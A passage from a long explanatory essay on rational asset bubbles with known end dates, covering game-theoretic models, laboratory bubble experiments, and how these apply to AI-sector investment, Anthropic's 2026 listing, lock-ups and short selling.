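| Fourth middleman | 50% | $60 |
| User | – | $120 |

If the word has reached only the user, everyone knows that the asset is worthless, yet its price climbs from $24 to $60, rising by 25 percent, then 33 percent, then 50 percent, before the user refuses to buy. The increases get larger because each middleman is less likely to find a buyer than the one before and needs a bigger profit in return for the risk. This pattern holds even if the situations aren't all equally likely, as long as word is no more likely to travel a long way than a short way.

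Backward induction produces this bubble rather than ruling it out. The last sale can go through at a positive price because a user who has heard nothing has good reason to buy. Each middleman is guessing whether he will meet such a user.

The chance of a bubble increases with the number of middlemen, from 50 percent with four to 80 percent with sixteen. If news is less likely to get lost, bubbles are rarer and shorter, but prices are higher during them.

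The theory's main weakness is that it requires the user not to see earlier prices. When the asset is valuable, the middlemen know that the user will pay $120, so every price in the chain is $120. A user who saw that the first middleman had paid only $24 would therefore know that the asset was worthless. If prices are public, the bubble survives only if the probabilities are exactly right, as in Conlon's model. The theory therefore suits houses and private deals better than shares on a stock exchange.

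An official announcement of whether the user has heard would end the bubble, but wouldn't make anyone better off on average. Without the announcement, the owner receives $120 in one of the eight situations and $24 in five, an average of $30. With it, the owner receives $120 in two situations and nothing in the others, which also averages $30. This result requires traders to be risk-neutral. In examples with risk-averse traders, revealing all the information makes people worse off if the middlemen dislike risk, but better off if only the user does.

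### A buyer who might be the last

The simplest version of the problem has two buyers and a useless asset. Kobayashi (2026), in *Endogenous collapse of resource-rational bubbles*, takes it from a model by Janet Hua Jiang and colleagues. Each buyer thinks there is an even chance of being the last. A buyer who pays *p* can resell for *p*′ if another buyer follows, and otherwise gets nothing. The expected profit is

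½ × (*p*′ − *p*) + ½ × (0 − *p*) = ½*p*′ − *p*.

A risk-neutral buyer would therefore buy if half the resale price is more than the price paid. For example, the buyer would pay $100 for an even chance to resell at $220, but not at $180.

If the first buyer pays $100 and the second has to pay $220, the second can tell from the price that nobody will follow. Kobayashi avoids this problem by having both pay the same price in goods they produce themselves. Goods worth $100 to the person who receives them cost only $50 to make, so a buyer gives up $50 for an even chance of getting $100 and breaks even on average. This bubble also depends on an exact ratio, because no constant positive price would work if the goods cost slightly more or less than half their value to make.

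Kobayashi then puts a longer chain of buyers before these two. The earlier buyers know their positions in the chain, and everyone knows when the last period will be. Each earlier buyer accepts the asset because the next buyer will accept it too. This is possible because neither of the last two buyers knows which of them is last.

### When finding out becomes worth the cost

Suppose the last two buyers can pay beforehand to learn which of them will come last. Half the time, the information would save a buyer from spending $50 on an asset that nobody else will buy, so it is worth up to $25. It is worth less when the end is far away, because the saving comes later and the bubble may burst first.

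Kobayashi finds that the bubble collapses as soon as information about a buyer's place in the sequence costs less than it is worth, even though nobody pays for it. Suppose the information is worth $22 and its cost falls to $20. If the buyers expected the bubble to continue, they would all pay to learn their places. The last buyer would then refuse the asset, so the one before would refuse it too, and so on back to the first, making the price zero from the start. Knowing their places would then be worth nothing, so nobody would pay to learn them. No set of expectations is consistent with the bubble continuing, so the asset's price falls to zero at once.

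The cost changes randomly from period to period. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything between zero and $100, and that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. The chance of collapse is then about 12 percent in the fifth-last period, 16 percent in the fourth-last and 23 percent in the third-last. It rises because the information becomes more valuable as the end approaches. Earlier buyers want compensation for that risk, so if their goods cost as much to make as they are worth, the price has to rise by 26, 32 and 43 percent going into those three periods.

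This means a crash could happen without bad news, simply because it has become cheaper to find out who will be left holding the asset. The argument requires that others can see how many people have bought the information. Otherwise, a trader who had secretly learned their own place might still find a buyer.

### How the models compare

The models differ most in what traders know about when the bubble must end. Conlon, Kobayashi, and *Rational bubbles and middlemen* all have a last date that everyone knows, and their bubbles rely on traders not knowing something else.

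| Model | What traders know about the end | Who loses | Are traders risk-neutral? | What public information would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon | The exact last date | Whoever holds the asset when the news turns bad | Yes | Announcing that everyone knows the asset is worthless bursts the bubble |
| Abreu and Brunnermeier | It comes within a fixed time of an unknown start | Mistaken buyers, and traders who sell too late | Yes; risk-averse traders would sell gradually | Surprise news can cause a crash, or strengthen the bubble if too few sell |
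| Doblas-Madrid and Lansing | The overpricing began at an unknown time, and the crash comes when the first group sells | Investors who buy near the peak | Yes | Revealing when the overpricing began ends the bubble |
| Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, with fast-growing dividends | The date after which no bubble is possible, but not when others will sell | Investors who still hold the asset after the first group sells | Yes | Revealing the dividend date ends the bubble |
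| *Rational bubbles and middlemen* | The exact number of trades | The middleman who can't find a buyer | Yes, apart from two examples | Announcing whether the user knows ends the bubble, but leaves average gains unchanged |
| Kobayashi | The exact last date, but the last two buyers don't know their order | The last buyer | Yes | Telling the last two buyers their order ends the bubble |

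## Whether people stop buying when they know the end is near

In theory, a bubble can survive a known end date if traders are unsure what the others will do. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way, because the experimenter decides what an asset pays and when trading stops, so its fundamental value is known.

### Markets with a known last period

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the standard design. Participants traded an asset for 15 or 30 periods. After each period, each share paid the same random dividend. Everyone knew the odds, so anyone could calculate the asset's fundamental value by multiplying the average dividend by the number of periods left.

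In 14 of 22 experiments, the price rose above the fundamental value and then crashed. Prices in such markets typically climb too high after the first few periods and collapse towards the end, when few chances to resell remain. Williams and colleagues also found that prices tended to rise after periods with more offers to buy than to sell. When the two were equal, the price fell by about one average dividend, as the fundamental value did.

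Bubbles shrink when the same people trade in the same market repeatedly. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005), in *Bubbles and Experience*, tested whether this still happens when some traders are new. Groups of six students traded an asset that had equal odds of paying nothing or 20 cents in each of ten periods, so its expected value fell from $1 in the first period to 10 cents in the last. After three rounds, newcomers replaced two or four members of each group for a fourth round. The table shows how closely prices tracked the asset's expected value, averaged over five sessions of each kind. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

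| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers in round 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Four newcomers in round 4 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Even when only two of the six traders were experienced, prices on average stayed about as close to value as in the third round. About thirty economists guessed the result at a conference, and all but four expected bubbles with either number of newcomers. In three of the ten sessions, however, the fit between price and value in the last round was below 0.12, and in one of those the price rose while the value fell.

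Experienced traders earned $8.53 to $9.10 on average in the fourth round and newcomers $6.45 to $6.97, although each could expect $8 without trading. The experienced traders profited from the newcomers, but not by riding a large bubble. Dufwenberg and colleagues see this as evidence against theories in which a few irrational traders push prices far from value. But unlike investors in real markets, the experienced traders knew exactly when the newcomers would arrive and how many there would be.

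Later experiments found that experience does not always prevent bubbles. In *Bubbles and Experience: An Experiment with a Steady Inflow of New Traders*, newcomers kept arriving, and bubbles were not significantly smaller by the third round. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, had some participants trade with each other and others only forecast prices, and bubbles persisted in both cases. Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith showed in 2008 that bubbles can return when experienced traders face a market with different dividends and more cash.

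*Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, a review by Porter and Smith, concludes that traders need experience as a group before they reliably trade at fundamental value. Investors in AI have little of this experience, because many are new to the market and the technology is new to all of them.

### Speculation or confusion

Participants in these markets might overpay because they hope to resell, or because they don't understand that the asset's value falls every period. Only the first explanation would support the greater-fool theories.

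In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tried to separate speculation from mistakes by banning resale. Some participants still paid more than the dividends were worth. One version of the experiment added a second market so that people wouldn't buy out of boredom. In that version, 6 of 36 participants made at least one trade that could only leave them worse off.

Tucker and Xu tested this design again in *Nonspeculative bubbles revisited* and also found bubbles, but they argue that other features of the design may push prices up. A later experiment removed the incentive to speculate without adding those features, and bubbles effectively disappeared, even though participants could still be confused.

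Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl found in 2012 that overpricing fell sharply when their instructions described the asset as a share in a gold mine that was running out. This suggests that many participants in the standard design don't expect the value to decline. But that can't fully explain the bubbles, because they also form in experiments where the fundamental value stays constant.

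Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017), in *It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in An Experimental Asset Market*, measured how much confusion and uncertainty about other traders each contribute to errors in price forecasts. They asked people to forecast prices before trading with either five other people or five computer traders. Trading with computers removes doubt about how other people will behave, so the remaining errors are due to confusion. The two causes contributed equally to the typical error. Uncertainty about others mattered more among people with perfect scores on a short reasoning test, but had no significant effect among low scorers.

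People can also understand an asset's value and still overpay. In *Institutionalization in Efficient Markets*, Levine and Zajac (2016) asked 62 students to price an asset before trading it. In nine of ten sessions, the students' estimates were closer to the fundamental value than their later trading prices were. Their errors also became more alike as trading went on. Levine and Zajac conclude that the group developed its own idea of a normal price. They reject the greater-fool explanation because they found no overconfidence, which is a weak reason because a trader can expect to find a later buyer without being overconfident.

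### Buying something that everyone knows is worthless

*The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2013) avoids the problem of the declining value by using an asset that never pays anything and telling everyone so. Three traders each get one chance to buy it. The first price is a random power of ten, such as 1, 10 or 100, and each later price is ten times the one before. A trader puts in €1, and an outside financier supplies the rest and takes a proportional share of the proceeds. A trader who resells ends up with €10, one who buys and can't resell gets nothing, and one who refuses to buy keeps the €1.

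Traders don't know their place in the sequence, but they can infer something about it from the price. In some versions the first price has a cap. If the cap is 10,000, the third price can't exceed 1,000,000, so anyone offered the asset at 1,000,000 must be last and should refuse. Everyone offered it at a lower price should then refuse too, by backward induction. Without a cap, nobody can be sure of being last, and rational traders may buy if they expect others to.

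In the main experiment, 234 business students each played once. Of the 29 who knew they were last, only three bought. People further from the highest possible price bought much more often. The table shows the chance that a risk-neutral participant would buy when there is a cap, calculated from Moinas and Pouget's estimates. It leaves out the small, statistically insignificant effects of the price and the level of the cap.

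| Tenfold increases left before the highest possible price | Could the trader be last? | Chance of buying |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certainly last | 14% |
| One or two | Possibly | 49% |
| One or two | No | 68% |
| Three or more | Possibly | 73% |
| Three or more | No | 98% |

If everyone were rational and knew that the others were too, every figure in the last column would be zero. The 68 percent is especially striking because it comes from a version in which the first price was always 1. Traders who saw a price of 1, 10 or 100 could therefore tell exactly how far they were from the end of the game.

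A distant cap made little difference to how often traders bought. When the first price was capped at 10,000, 64 percent of traders who couldn't tell whether they were last bought, compared with 54 percent when there was no cap. Among traders who could be sure they weren't last, 92 percent bought with the cap and 100 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the roughly 60 people in each version may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

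### Why a few mistakes at the end are enough

Buying in this game can make sense even for a trader who reasons perfectly. Since 3 of the 29 last traders bought, a trader who knew they were second to last could expect €10 × 3/29 = €1.03 from buying, slightly more than the €1 from refusing. If second traders buy half the time, the first trader can expect €5 from buying.

One model that fits the results well assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. If *u* is the expected payoff from buying, in euros, and λ is how strongly people respond to payoffs, then

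chance of buying = 1/(1 + *e*^(λ(1 − *u*))).

Suppose λ is 2.2. The last trader can't resell, so *u* is zero and they mistakenly buy 10 percent of the time. That gives the second trader an expected payoff of €1 from buying, the same as from refusing, so they buy half the time. The first trader can then expect €5 from buying and almost always buys.

Real participants were less consistent than this example. Without a cap, a trader offered a price of 100 or more had a 3 in 7 chance of not being last. If 54 percent of the next traders bought, buying was worth about €2.31 on average, yet 46 percent refused to buy. Moinas and Pouget found that people bought too often where theory rules out a bubble and too rarely where it allows one.

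They also tested a model in which traders expect the next person to behave like the average of a broad group, instead of working out what that particular person will know. It fitted the results about as well as the other model, except in the version where everyone knew their place. In both models, the bubble depends on what traders expect others to do, and nobody has to think the asset is worth anything.

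Worthless tokens can also serve as money. Janet Hua Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Money Essential?*, had people trade with tokens in markets that ended after a fixed number of steps. People produced more and were better off with tokens when the tokens could, in theory, have value. But they sometimes accepted tokens even when, in theory, everyone should have refused them.

### Professionals and larger stakes

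The stakes in these experiments were small. Nobody in the bubble game could lose more than €1, and participants won €3.35 on average. Fund managers have much more reason to think carefully, but careful thought can also lead them to buy.

Business experience doesn't remove the effect either. Moinas and Pouget repeated their game with executive MBA students, who also speculated. Levine and Zajac note that researchers have seen bubbles in laboratory markets made up of managers and professional traders.

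Real markets seldom have a known last date, but *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (2011), by Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu, describes one that did. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until an expiry date, and is worthless if the share stays above that price. Between 2005 and 2008, Chinese share prices rose so far that more than a dozen put warrants were almost certain to expire worthless. Investors could see both the share prices and the expiry dates, yet they kept trading the warrants heavily at inflated prices. Restrictions on short selling kept sceptics from pushing the prices down.

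This is better evidence than a student experiment that a published end date doesn't stop people from overpaying with their own money. It is weaker evidence about large institutions, because individual investors did most of the trading in China.

The best evidence on professional investors comes from the internet boom. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) used regulatory filings to see which shares hedge funds owned. Expensive technology shares made up a larger part of the funds' holdings than of the market. This gap was widest in September 1999, about six months before technology share prices peaked. The funds also tended to cut their holdings of individual companies before those companies' shares fell, often moving into others that were still rising. They made money on the way up and avoided much of the crash, though some, such as Soros's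 Quantum Fund, sold too late.

The filings list only shares that a fund owns, so a fund could have been betting against the same companies through short sales. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore checked the funds' returns, which also rose and fell with technology shares. The timing of the funds' sales suggests that many managers knew prices were too high, although they could also have sold to reduce risk or because the shares had reached a target price.

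The hedge funds' success supports the theory that skilled investors may ride a bubble instead of ending it. It doesn't show what they would do if they knew the end date, because the internet boom had none. In the bubble game, people reliably stopped buying only when they knew that they themselves could not resell. A professional who expects to sell well before the end doesn't have that reason to stop, even if the date is public.

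Experience seems to matter among professionals too. Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel found in 2009 that younger mutual fund managers held more technology shares than older ones around the peak of the internet boom, and that the younger managers tended to buy after prices had risen.

The supply of money may matter as much as the traders' skill. In *Cash Inflow and Trading Horizon in Asset Markets*, Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2016) ran 36 laboratory markets and found bubbles and crashes in those that combined a long trading horizon with an inflow of cash. AI investors have both, since most of them expect to be able to trade for years and new money is still arriving. The experiment is a reason to expect that a distant end date will restrain buyers less while funding is plentiful, though it can't show how large an AI bubble would become.

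## Which end dates AI investors face, and who can sell before them

The classical argument against bubbles depends on everyone knowing the last trading date, and few AI assets have one. Some payments end on a fixed day, but other parts of the boom must stop eventually and nobody can say when. AI that could do most human work might arrive within a few years or never. A bubble also needs owners who can sell before the end, and some of the biggest spenders on AI can't.

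### Dates that everyone knows

Debt has the clearest end dates. A company that sells a ten-year bond must repay it on a stated day, and nobody can trade the bond after that. Buyers know the largest payments they can receive, so they have little reason to pay more for the bond than those payments are worth.

Contracts for computing power have dates too. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft runs until May 2033. Augment, which holds a position in Anthropic, also lists in *Anthropic's S-1* more than $100 billion promised to Amazon's cloud business, a reported $36 billion chip lease, and a contract with xAI worth $1.25 billion a month. The xAI contract runs until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. In March 2026, Microsoft had $196.6 billion in leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Wachter and Wachter report that these leases start at various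 times up to Microsoft's 2031 financial year.

None of these dates ends trading in the companies' shares, because a company can refinance a loan or sign another contract. The dates are also years apart, so none of them resembles the last period in Conlon's market. A debt maturity matters to shareholders mainly because a company that can't refinance may fail, and nobody knows in advance whether lenders will agree.

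### Limits that nobody can date

Everyone knows that a chip bought today will one day be scrap, but estimates of its useful life range from one year to six, so buyers have no particular end date to reason backward from. The bubble in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model relies on similar uncertainty, but chips are a poor candidate for that kind of bubble because most buyers want to use them rather than resell them.

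A developer that loses money will run out of cash unless investors supply more, but when that would happen is also uncertain. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. At the third quarter's operating loss of $567 million, that money would last about 50 years. If revenue halved and costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and it would last just over three years. These estimates exclude the cash Anthropic already had and any spending on equipment. Anthropic could also raise more, including up to $10 billion that Google has agreed to provide under certain conditions.

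Anyone can do this calculation for Anthropic because its accounts are public. OpenAI is still private, so its managers and main investors know much more than outsiders about how long its money will last. Their knowledge is closer to the private information in Conlon's model.

Shortages of electricity and chips limit how fast companies can build, and so does the size of the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capital spending will grow by 44 percent in 2027, to 3.4 percent of American GDP. If spending kept growing at that rate while GDP grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach 18 percent of GDP in 2032. That is slightly more than the share all American businesses and households now spend on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. The growth must slow before then, but that could happen in 2028 or in 2031.

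A slowdown would hurt chip makers first, because their sales are other companies' capital spending. Finished data centres would still be worth something, and they might earn more if a lack of power caused the slowdown. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that it is "very hard to get the timing right" in building booms like this one, and that investors often take on too much debt.

### AI that can do most human work

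Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do most human work. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after the prediction, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

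Other researchers doubt there will be a clear arrival date. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also in November, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. Wachter and Wachter assume coin tosses for 2029 and 2030. For each year after that, they infer from share prices about a 4 percent chance of another jump in productivity, which implies a one in three chance of at least one jump in any given decade.

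There is therefore no known date by which such AI must arrive. Its arrival may also bring a payoff, unlike the end in most bubble models. Kobayashi's asset is worthless to whoever holds it last, whereas a company that owned AI able to do most human work might become enormously profitable.

Suppose a share pays nothing until this AI arrives, when the holder receives *D*. If the chance of arrival is *h* every year and investors require a return of *r*, the share's fundamental value *f* must satisfy

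(1 + *r*) × *f* = *h* × *D* + (1 − *h*) × *f*,

which gives *f* = *h* × *D*/(*r* + *h*). The table uses a required return of 5 percent and compares two investors at the end of 2026. One thinks there is an even chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and the other by the end of 2040.

| | Even chance by 2030 | Even chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival each year | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Yearly price rise needed if the share becomes worthless on arrival | 25% | 10% |
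| Fundamental value if the share pays $150 on arrival | $114 | $74 |

If the AI's arrival makes the share worthless, the share's price has to keep rising until then, as in Blanchard and Watson's model. If its arrival pays $150, the price can stay flat for years and still be fair, and nobody needs to find a later buyer. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's model, which has a single dividend on a random date, is a better guide to this case than models in which the asset ends at zero. The investor who expects the AI by 2030 would also buy at $90 from the one who expects it by 2040, and neither would think the price unfair.

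However, the payoff may not reach shareholders. If five developers are equally likely to win, and the winner's shares pay $150 while the others' pay nothing, each share's fundamental value falls by four fifths, to about $23 or $15. Competition could also pass the gains to customers, and a government might tax the winner heavily or take it over. An investor who counts on advanced AI therefore has to predict both when it will arrive and who will keep the profits.

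### Selling a data centre and selling a share

A hyperscaler that loses faith in AI can't sell its data centres quickly. A gigawatt of data centres costs about $41 billion, and the companies most able to buy it are other hyperscalers, which would probably have too much capacity at the same time. Some owners do sell early. Meta sold 80 percent of the equity in its Hyperion data centre, but it will pay to use the site, so it still needs the computing power to be worth the rent. The new owners depend on Meta for that rent.

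The hyperscaler's shareholders can sell within seconds, so some of them may care only about next month's price.

Shares in private developers fall between these cases. Holders have to find their own buyer and usually need the company's permission to sell. Large sales have still happened. In 2024, the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold Anthropic shares to institutions for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*.

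### Anthropic's listing as an exit

Anthropic's listing gave thousands of holders a public market to sell in. While planning it, the company considered letting existing shareholders sell in the offering itself, along with setting longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing.

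Existing shareholders sold very little of the stock in Anthropic's IPO. Investors paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and $91.6 billion of that went to the company, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). The founders received most of the rest. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) calculates that the seven founders sold a total of $1.96 billion of shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4 percent of his holding.

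Employees and other insiders could sell more, up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, which was a tenth of the shares their lock-ups covered. Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that outsiders can't yet know how much they sold. $25 billion would be 224 million shares at the first day's opening price of $111.50, or 258 million at its closing price of about $97. Either would be most of what the insiders could sell.

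The table shows when further holders may sell, using MarketWatch's figures from the prospectus.

| Date | Shares that become available | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, November 2026 | 1,127 million | 1,127 million |
| First day of trading, staff and other insiders | 315 million | 1,442 million |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1,745 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million |
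| 19 January | 353 million | 2,401 million |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2,754 million |
| Just after the 2026 results | about 1,700 million | about 4,450 million |

More shares can be sold after later results, and the founders can sell 29 percent of theirs about 180 days after the debut. The December release is small compared with the 857 million shares traded on the first day. The much larger release after the annual results is worth about $187 billion at $110 a share, roughly the price on 2 December. That is twice what the public offering raised.

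Lock-ups have much the same effect as a short-sale constraint. Employees who think the shares are overpriced can't sell the locked ones, so optimists have more influence on the price. The economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2003 that the end of many lock-ups helped burst the internet bubble, because it let pessimistic holders sell. The venture investor Jack Selby has similarly warned that Anthropic's later lock-up expiries could contribute to a wider market fall, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

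But everyone can read the dates in the prospectus, so any price fall that traders expect should come before those dates. Traders don't know how many holders will sell, which is the uncertainty that matters in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

Buyers can't easily tell whether an employee selling shares is pessimistic or just needs cash, much as in Doblas-Madrid's 2012 model. Many employees have good reasons to sell shares they consider cheap, such as buying a house or not wanting all their savings in their employer. Novaknown notes that ordinary employees don't have to report their trades. Senior officers do have to report theirs. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) lists the sale of $75 million of shares by Anthropic's finance chief among the pessimists' arguments.

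### Finding the next buyer

Venture capital funds are the holders most like the traders in the models, because they buy shares to sell them later. At the offering price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock. Matt Murphy of Menlo described the job to CNBC as getting "dollars back into foundations and endowments", which supply much of the money these funds invest. A typical fund lasts about ten years, so it has an end date whatever happens to AI. Having an end date does not mean a fund overpaid. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion.

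Some of the next buyers will buy regardless of price. The index company MSCI scheduled Anthropic's entry into its indexes for the close of trading on 30 November, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Holders therefore knew in advance that a large group of buyers would arrive on that date, two weeks before the first big lock-up release.

Anthropic's share price has moved a lot in its first weeks of trading. People who bought at the first public price of $111.50 had lost 27 percent by 24 November, when the shares closed at $81.91. By 2 December the price had recovered to $109.92. Purchases by index funds may have helped. A rise of about a third in five trading days shows that the company's accounts leave its value very uncertain, but it doesn't show which price was more accurate.

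Other AI companies have found it harder to attract buyers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that weak interest from investors led OpenAI to lower its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The delay means OpenAI's staff and early investors must rely on private sales for longer. A listing doesn't guarantee them a good price either. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* notes that this hurt employees who had kept theirs.

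### Where short sellers can act

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. This is almost impossible with a private developer because there is no open market in which to borrow or buy its shares. Sceptics can short a listed company that owns part of the developer, but this is a crude bet. Someone who shorted Alphabet before November because they thought Anthropic was overpriced would mostly have been betting against Alphabet's own businesses.

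Anthropic's listing quickly changed this. American exchanges introduced options on its shares on 23 November (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*). By noon the next day, traders had traded almost 500,000 contracts, some of them bets on further falls, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Moadel reports that the exchange company CME plans to add futures on 21 December. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports a rise in short interest, the number of shares that short sellers have borrowed and sold but not yet bought back. The supply of shares to borrow still limits their bets, but it should grow as the lock-ups end.

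Sceptics have long been able to sell Nvidia and the hyperscalers short, and they seem to be betting more heavily against AI companies in general. Short interest rose in 14 of 16 AI stocks in early November, including some whose prices were rising, according to Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*. Some of these positions may be hedges by investors who own other AI shares, rather than bets that prices are too high.

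The models of Conlon and of Harrison and Kreps both require a limit on short selling, so they fit private developers best, followed by newly listed companies with most of their shares still locked up. Wang and Chen also see the most risk in private developers, though for different reasons. A bubble in Nvidia or Microsoft would need another explanation, such as buyers with mistaken beliefs or sceptics who are afraid to act too early.

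That fear is reasonable, since anyone who sold Anthropic short at the close on 24 November had lost 34 percent by 2 December, even if the shares were overpriced. Private share prices can fall without short sellers. OpenAI had to lower its target because it needed new investors and too few were willing to pay the old price.

### Traders and contestants

Venture funds, hedge funds and employees with shares to sell resemble the traders in the bubble models. They can profit from an overpriced share if they sell before the price falls, and their main problem is guessing when others will sell. Index funds buy and sell by rule, so they can buy shares from these investors without betting on resale.

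Hyperscalers resemble contestants when they build data centres. They can't count on reselling the equipment, so they expect their return to come from customers or a larger market share. A known end date would therefore not stop them from racing, though it might stop a trader from buying. Developers are contestants too, but they depend on money from traders who buy their shares. If those traders lose confidence, a developer may have to leave the race even though its managers still want to compete.

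Several participants are both contestants and potential resellers. Amazon and Google build data centres that would be hard to sell, but they also own Anthropic shares worth about $316 billion, which they could sell more easily once the lock-ups end. Seven technology companies and affiliates, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google, bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Most of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, so they may gain from its growth even if they never resell the shares at a profit. Anthropic's founders sold only a small part of their holdings and control just over half the votes, so they are mainly contestants for now.

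## Risk aversion, borrowed money and who bears the losses

Most models of bubbles with a last date assume that traders are risk-neutral. Real investors usually want a higher expected return for taking a large risk, which makes an overpriced asset harder to sell. But many buyers of AI assets use other people's money, and a buyer who can pass on the losses may accept a bet that loses money on average.

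### What a cautious buyer would need

Conlon's risk-neutral traders would pay up to $1 for an even chance of $2 or nothing. Economists often model a more cautious trader with logarithmic utility, which means that halving the trader's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps.

Suppose such a buyer stakes a share *f* of their wealth, and each dollar staked becomes either *X* dollars or nothing, with equal odds. As a multiple of what they started with, the buyer ends up with 1 − *f* + *fX* or 1 − *f*. The bet is just acceptable when

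½ ln(1 − *f* + *fX*) + ½ ln(1 − *f*) = 0,

which gives *X* = 1 + 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of wealth at stake | Good outcome needed for each $1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2.01 |
| 20% | $2.25 |
| 50% | $3.00 |
| 90% | $11.00 |

Risk aversion hardly matters when this buyer stakes a small share of their wealth, but no payoff is large enough to make them risk all of it. The required growth also rises during a boom, because the asset makes up more of the buyer's wealth after each price rise. If someone starts with a fifth of their wealth in the asset and sells none of it as good news arrives, the price has to rise 2.25-fold, then 2.56-fold, then 3.44-fold.

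This is only the buyer's condition, not a full equilibrium. If prices had to rise faster, later buyers would need more money, owners would have different reasons to sell, and traders would draw different conclusions from each sale.

Investors can keep each stake small by owning many different assets, but this doesn't help if the assets all fall together. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in listed data centre landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much as it does. They have also become as sensitive to non-AI shares as to AI shares, so they offer little protection against a general fall.

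Risk aversion holds back sceptics too. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility thinks a share has a 60 percent chance of becoming worthless and a 40 percent chance of doubling. The trader would sell short shares worth only 20 percent of their wealth, even though they expect the price to fall. *Why Bubbles Occur* gives this caution as one reason rational traders may leave an asset overpriced. It also describes a 2006 model by Harrison Hong and colleagues in which even the most optimistic investors don't want to own too much of one company. When insiders become free to sell, the price has to fall until less optimistic investors will buy. Anthropic's lock-up expiries could have this effect even if the insiders know nothing bad about the company.

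### Proofs with risk-averse traders

A bubble can survive some risk aversion. Moinas and Pouget (2013) prove this in *Supplement to "The Bubble Game"* for the version of their game with no cap on the first price. Each price of the worthless asset is *m* times the one before, instead of ten times. A trader who might be last still has a 3 in 7 chance of reselling, so risk-neutral traders will buy if *m* is at least 7/3, or about 2.3.

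For traders who stake all their wealth, Moinas and Pouget measure risk aversion by a number θ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral trader and 1 for logarithmic utility. The bubble is possible if every trader satisfies

θ ≤ 1 − ln(7/3)/ln *m*.

When prices rise tenfold, as in the experiment, the limit on θ is 0.63. A trader with a θ of 0.5 needs the price to rise at least 5.4-fold. A trader with logarithmic utility never stakes all their wealth, but would stake up to about 79 percent of it on the tenfold bet.

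The condition has to hold for every trader, so a bold trader may still refuse to buy for fear that the next one will be too cautious to buy from them. The proof also assumes that prices have no upper limit, which means traders could be rich enough to pay any price. It covers a market with a fixed number of trades, but not one with a fixed amount of money.

Zhang and Zheng's model and *Rational bubbles and middlemen* also allow bubbles among traders who dislike risk or losses. Liu and colleagues derive a bubble from people's wish to smooth their spending over time, which usually goes with risk aversion. These results show that a bubble with a last date can exist despite risk aversion, but not how much risk aversion it could survive in a market like the one for AI shares.

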